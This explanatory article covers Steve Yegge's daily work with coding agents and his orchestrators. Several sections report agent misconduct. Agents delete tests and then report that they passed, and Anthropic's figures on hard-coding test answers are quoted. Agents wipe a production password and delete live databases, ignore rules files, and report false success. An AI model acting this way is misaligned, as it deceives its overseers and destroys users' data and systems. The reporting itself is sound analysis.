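The third was cost. Yegge said Claude Code sent every request to the same expensive model, even a question about whether a file still existed. He said Anthropic had built the world's biggest ant, whereas nature builds swarms of ants, an image he borrowed from his friend Brendan Hopper of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

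Yegge was wrong when he said of the specialised divers that "Nobody's doing this". Amp, built by his former colleagues, had been able to hand specialised tasks to subagents since June 2025, and in October it gained one for searching code on GitHub. These subagents were much less ambitious than what he had in mind.

Until orchestrators arrived, he wanted people to learn Claude Code and give up their IDEs. He said anyone still using an IDE on 1 January 2026 would be "a bad engineer". (Latent Space's summary of his interview gives the year as 2025, evidently by mistake.) He said that Swyx, one of the conference's founders, had asked him for hot takes, and the audience laughed. The advice was odd if he meant it seriously, since he had just explained that most developers found Claude Code too hard to use.

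### From Gas Town to Wheelhouse

Yegge launched Gas Town, his fourth attempt at an orchestrator, on the day of the deadline. He had built the first on Temporal, a system for running long, multi-step jobs reliably, and in September he had told the Las Vegas audience to use only orchestrators built on it. By January he had dropped Temporal from his own orchestrator because he found it too cumbersome for the tiny steps agents need.

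He had built the first two orchestrators to make agents better, but with Gas Town he was trying to run more of them, and wrote that he had "given up on quality and switched my focus to quantity". Claude Code still did the coding, in groups of sessions that divided up the work and sent each other messages. He now judged agents partly by how well they could serve as workers in someone else's system, and complained that the vendors, more than 30 by his count, were still designing them as partners for a human programmer.

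He admitted that Gas Town was sloppy and needed a lot of steering, but he expected it to improve during 2026 even if he did no more work on it, first of all because the models would get smarter. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (August 2026), however, Yegge wrote that it had worked "brilliantly" with Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6, and he blamed its later collapse mainly on Opus 4.7.

He acknowledged other problems, and the model may not have been the only cause. Gas Town's agents were constantly rewriting Gas Town, so the harness was changing along with the model. He had also used Gas Town only on itself, so it is hard to know how seriously to take his word "brilliantly".

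After this he gave up on reusable harnesses. He now uses Wheelhouse, a private harness he built for himself, and argues that every harness should be part of the application it works on. He predicted that the people selling ready-made ones "will all soon be bebroke". If he is right, ranking Claude Code against Codex and Amp will soon be pointless. But his evidence is mostly one programmer's work on one game, and he still urges everyone to use Beads, the reusable issue tracker he wrote for agents.

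In the same essay, Yegge gives much of the credit to a better model. He had been waiting for one that could understand Wyvern, his old online game. Opus couldn't, but Claude Fable 5 could, and by August it had worked through more than half of what he called a 100-year backlog.

By November his emphasis had shifted again. Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026) introduces an interview about teams of agents that hold lasting roles and work around the clock. Yegge described failures in which agents locked themselves into rigid rules, and argued that the future lies in swarms of small models rather than ever-larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with his August account that he could return to his game only after a stronger model came out.

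## How did he work with agents each day, and what went wrong?

In June 2025, before he had a working orchestrator, Yegge supervised his agents by hand. He gave his most detailed account of the routine to the Changelog hosts. A script updated Claude Code, Codex and Amp each morning, and he then kept about four agents running, each with its own directory and job.

One agent only maintained his Emacs configuration. Three others worked on his game, Wyvern. The first fixed bugs or did whatever else he needed, and was idle about half the time. The second wrote tests. The third was building a new client, the program that players run, to replace all the old ones. He had chosen the game partly because he had written the code himself and could see when an agent got something wrong. But the new client used Node and React, which he didn't know, so when the agent did something he didn't understand, he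 asked it to explain.

He couldn't keep more than four agents supplied with work, which he said was mostly because he wasn't coding full time. He had 40 or 50 terminal sessions in Emacs and could switch between them faster than he could find the right window with a mouse.

At first he checked the new client by eye. When he told the agent that a button was in the wrong place, it would move the button to another wrong place. A colleague suggested Puppeteer, a tool that lets a program control a web browser and take screenshots. With it, the agent could find and fix misplaced buttons itself. Yegge called watching the agent "life-changing", then added that it "wrote a bunch of garbage".

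### Talking to the plan

His first rule for beginners was "never talk to them. Always talk to the plan." Each agent had a plan in a text file that both he and the agent could read. When he wanted something done, he put it in the file, then told the agent to read the file or pasted the relevant part into the conversation.

He needed the file because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Instructions, code and command output all fill it. When it is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, and much of the detail is lost. Yegge compared this to *50 First Dates*, a film about a woman who loses her memory every night and watches a video each morning to catch up. A file on disk survives both compaction and crashes, and he could give it to a different agent or continue from it on another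 computer.

Skimming the plan also let him catch some mistakes early, because he could see when an agent was about to do something he didn't want. But agents wrote far too many plans, and he had to keep telling them which one replaced the others.

He also gave each conversation only one small task. If he asked an agent to solve a problem, make the solution elegant and write tests, it did all three badly. So he had it write the tests and the code in separate steps, then started a new conversation to plan improvements and another to carry them out. After each step he reviewed the changes and reran the tests. If the agent got stuck, he tried another model.

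Yegge and Kim noticed that they were using obscure commands neither had needed before in Git, the program that tracks versions of code. They eventually worked out that this was because they were combining the work of several agents, as a team leader combines the work of several people.

### The overnight repair

During this period, opening a terminal session in Yegge's Emacs setup began to take about a second, when it had once been instantaneous. He opened 30 sessions whenever Emacs started, so he had to wait half a minute. The cause could have been in any of hundreds of functions, spread over thousands of lines of configuration code that he was always changing.

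Late one night he told Amp to find out why the sessions had become slow, fix the problem, and verify that they were faster. He suggested that it use Emacs's remote-control commands so it could run the real program and test its changes.

He half expected to find the directory wrecked in the morning, because agents could be "like a toddler with a chainsaw on ice skates". Amp had traced the delay to lines 600 to 633 of one file. It had also fixed a related error that had bothered him for ages, in the setup of Tree-sitter, a tool that analyses the structure of code. The changes were ready for him to save to the project's history.

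The job suited an agent unusually well because the search was tedious and the agent could run the program itself and check its success by timing the startup. Yegge doesn't give the startup time after the repair, so we have only his word that it worked. The story is still a better example than most of his because he describes a specific fault and where the agent found it.

### Fifteen thousand lines a day

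His most productive agent wrote tests for Wyvern, a 30-year-old game with about half a million lines of code. He said the agent could write 10,000 to 15,000 lines a day. At that rate, the tests would be longer than the game in 33 to 50 days. He thought the work was low risk because the agent added tests without changing the game.

Line counts are a poor measure of test quality. A test based on existing code can easily record a bug as the correct behaviour. Thousands of lines can check the same thing several times, and a badly written test can pass whatever the code does. Yegge knew this and kept telling the agent to check that the tests covered everything and that it hadn't faked any. He didn't say how many bugs the tests found, which would have been more useful than a line count.

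Counting lines also hides how much code people throw away. Modern Descartes' *Strategies and Tactics for working with Coding Agents* (2025) describes a chemistry tutor whose code was about 98% AI-generated. The developer thought 250% was more accurate and put the human contribution at "+2%/-152%", meaning that the developer had removed about three-fifths of what the AI wrote.

### Tests that "passed away"

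Yegge warned the Changelog hosts that agents cheat. They would delete the tests and then report that all the tests had passed. This is reward hacking, which means meeting the stated goal while defeating its purpose.

One of the hosts asked whether Yegge could forbid it in a rules file, a set of standing instructions for the agent. Yegge said agents would ignore the file if he gave them too much to do. Once a conversation had used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, he said, the model had so much to handle that the rules became "more of a guidelines file".

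He also said that Claude 4 "cheats 67% less". The number comes from Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, a report on how the company tested them. On average, Claude Opus 4 hard-coded 67% less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded 69% less. Hard-coding means writing a program that just returns the answer a test expects. Neither figure is specifically about deleting tests.

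The averages hide large differences between the company's tests:

| Model | Cheating on tasks chosen because 3.7 cheated on them | Cheating on impossible tasks | Cheating on impossible tasks when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 51% | 19% |

Anthropic later corrected the last figure for Opus 4 from 5% to 19%. The system card still reports a fall of 67%, but a simple average of all six rates in the corrected table gives about 61%.

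For the impossible tasks, Anthropic ran Claude Code on jobs with a hidden flaw, such as a faulty test or missing software. In one, the model had to write a function for calculating integrals, but one of the four tests expected 0.152621 when the correct answer was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution and then hard-coded the expected answers to all four tests. Opus 4 hard-coded only the faulty test's answer and mentioned this at the end of its report. When also told to report incorrect tests instead of hard-coding their answers, Opus 4 left its solution alone and explained the mistake.

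So Yegge was too pessimistic about instructions, at least for short tasks with the newer models. But he was talking about long sessions, and Anthropic's result doesn't show that an instruction would still work after 100,000 tokens.

Reward hacking hasn't gone away. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 tests, reports rates of 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems. Telling the models not to cheat reduced these rates to 37.5% and 20%. Most programming tasks aren't impossible, so agents should cheat much less often in ordinary use. But a faulty test can make a task impossible, and the user may not know the test is faulty.

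### The lost password

By June, Yegge had turned off all permission checks. He didn't even run his agents in a Docker container, which would have separated them from the rest of his computer. He advised the Changelog audience not to copy him. In his essay for Sourcegraph that month, he compared working this way to driving a convertible with no seatbelt, and said he was never going back.

In July he gave an agent access to his live production systems on Google Cloud. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, he wrote that it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network". He warned that running agents with permission checks disabled is "dangerous and stupid", and that people should do it only if they're willing to take that kind of risk.

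He was evidently willing, since he begins the same post by saying that giving agents more and more freedom is one of his favourite things to do. He never pretended that his habits were safe, but readers who wanted to copy his speed had to work out for themselves how much of it depended on those habits.

Latent Space's notes on his December interview mention an agent that locked him out of production by changing his password to "fix" a problem. This is probably the same incident. He used it to warn against treating agents like people, and against the "hot hand" fallacy, the belief that a run of successes makes the next one more likely.

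Agents did more serious damage to other people's systems. That same July, Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that a Replit agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. In 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the software unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

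Yegge had removed both permission checks and limits on agent access. Permission checks help only if the person understands the command they are approving, and someone who has approved fifty harmless commands in a row may well approve a harmful one. Withholding access is a stronger protection, since an agent that can't get into a production database can't wipe its password.

### "I'll just write it myself"

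Jerod Santo, one of the Changelog hosts, wanted Yegge's version of the future but couldn't make it work. He already used AI to answer questions, explain error messages and rewrite single functions. Anything more ambitious felt like rolling dice and getting "snake eyes" too often. It seemed to waste his time, and he would think he might as well write the code himself.

Yegge conceded that this was a common complaint and that the tools were hard to use. He told beginners to pick a pet project and, when the agent produced garbage, to keep making the task smaller until the agent succeeded, sending work back a hundred times if necessary. He thought they would need about six months of daily use to feel comfortable, and that agents were still too raw for most paid work.

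His answer is hard to test, because he can blame any failure on too little practice. Santo's experience was also in line with the average slowdown in METR's first trial. Yegge's estimate of the practice required then rose even as the models improved, and by December he was saying it took 2,000 hours, or a full year of daily use, to be able to predict what a model would do. He may have been setting a higher standard, since he was now talking about trusting agents, which for him meant being able to predict them.

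Another complaint on the podcast was that watching a single agent work was boring, so Yegge recommended running several. He compared this to the part of an *Assassin's Creed* game where the player stops carrying out missions and sends other assassins instead. He had expected to hate that part, but found it addictive.

### The slot machine

Yegge thought coding agents were addictive in much the way slot machines are. Each request might produce something wonderful or wreck the project, and that unpredictability kept him using them. He said that at a conference in San Jose that April, the organisers had to drag three experienced programmers off stage who couldn't stop their demonstrations.

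He also had trouble stopping. An idle agent made him feel guilty, so to close his computer by 2am he would give every agent something to do and run out of the room. He admitted that this often failed. Running more agents made stopping harder, because one of them had always just finished and needed another task.

In early 2026 he still thought this was mostly good news. He told Software Engineering Daily that orchestrators came close to "maximizing dopamine", and hoped everyone would soon be building software and having fun. In the same interview he said he was exhausted and took naps throughout the day.

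That February, Yegge (2026) took the exhaustion more seriously in *The AI Vampire*. He argued that AI does the easy work and leaves people with a constant supply of difficult decisions. He told O'Reilly that this reminded him of Jeff Bezos at Amazon, whose staff solved the easy problems before meetings and brought him only the hard ones. Yegge could work like that comfortably for a few hours at a time, once or occasionally twice a day. He also argued that when someone works eight hours a day at ten times their old speed, the employer gets all the extra value while the worker burns out.

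In *The AI Vampire*, a short commentary on the essay, Willison (2026) reports that Yegge considers four hours of agent work a day realistic. O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt* gives his figure as no more than four or five. A few months earlier, Yegge had been using Claude Code for 14 hours a day. His new advice also fits badly with his 2,000-hour rule, because reaching 2,000 hours at four hours a day would take 500 days.

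### "Never watch them work"

For about six months, Yegge tried to watch every agent and catch strange-looking changes as they appeared. By early 2026 he had given this up. His rule was now "never watch them work", and he looked only at agents that had stopped. He expected them to make mistakes, as human engineers do, and planned to find the mistakes afterwards.

An agent might stop and report success with celebratory emojis while leaving work unmerged. Yegge wrote a closing checklist called "land the plane", which he said worked even when the agent had little context left. He also had new sessions look for abandoned work, because the old ones often failed to clean up.

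He also found a better way to enforce rules that his agents ignored. They kept opening pull requests on projects he controlled, although he had repeatedly told them not to. He stopped them with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before it uses a tool and that can block the action. A hook works no matter how full the context window is.

By December 2025 he was telling people to have agents review their own work several times, and to put 30% to 40% of their effort into code health, meaning finding and cleaning up bad code. He told Software Engineering Daily that he kept asking for reviews from different angles until the agent raised only trivial points. This should catch more mistakes than a single review, though an agent that has misread the task may misread it in every review.

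Beads, his issue tracker for agents, was the biggest test of this approach. It replaced the plan files, which quickly went out of date and which agents had to reread and interpret each time. Beads stores each task as a separate database entry, linked to related tasks, and keeps the history in Git. An agent that finds an unrelated problem can record it for later. Yegge said that before Beads, agents would attribute a broken build to someone else when an earlier session of the same agent had broken it.

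Agents wrote Beads, and Yegge had never read its code, although it had tens of thousands of users. When agents guessed commands that didn't exist, he had those commands added so the next guess would work. In a January 2026 post that Willison quoted, Yegge said Beads had more than 100 subcommands and that nearly every guess was correct.

Yegge also told Software Engineering Daily that the code from the same month was "garbage right now", though he was guessing this because he was a month behind on reviews. He said Beads worked, passed its tests and had much more test code than ordinary code, and he expected to clean it up within weeks.

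He was stricter when he thought the work mattered. When Beads was about to move to Dolt, a database with Git-like version control, he ordered "wave after wave" of reviews and asked Dolt's engineers to check the result. He also described a friend, one of the best engineers he knew, who reviewed everything the AI wrote and insisted that this made his code better. Yegge concluded that "quality is just a choice". He chose speed for most of his own projects and said he was lucky that nothing he was building had to work at all, a freedom few professional programmers have.

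Reviews didn't solve merging, which means combining changes that several people or agents have made to the same code. Two of his friends, each running about 20 agents, got angry with a colleague who had built something from information that was two hours old. The two friends had made six decisions since then. Latent Space's notes call merging the new "wall" for very productive teams, and mention a company that responded by allowing only one engineer per repository, where a project's code is stored. That prevents conflicting changes by different engineers, but it may leave nobody else who knows the code, and an engineer who works like Yegge may not have read it either.
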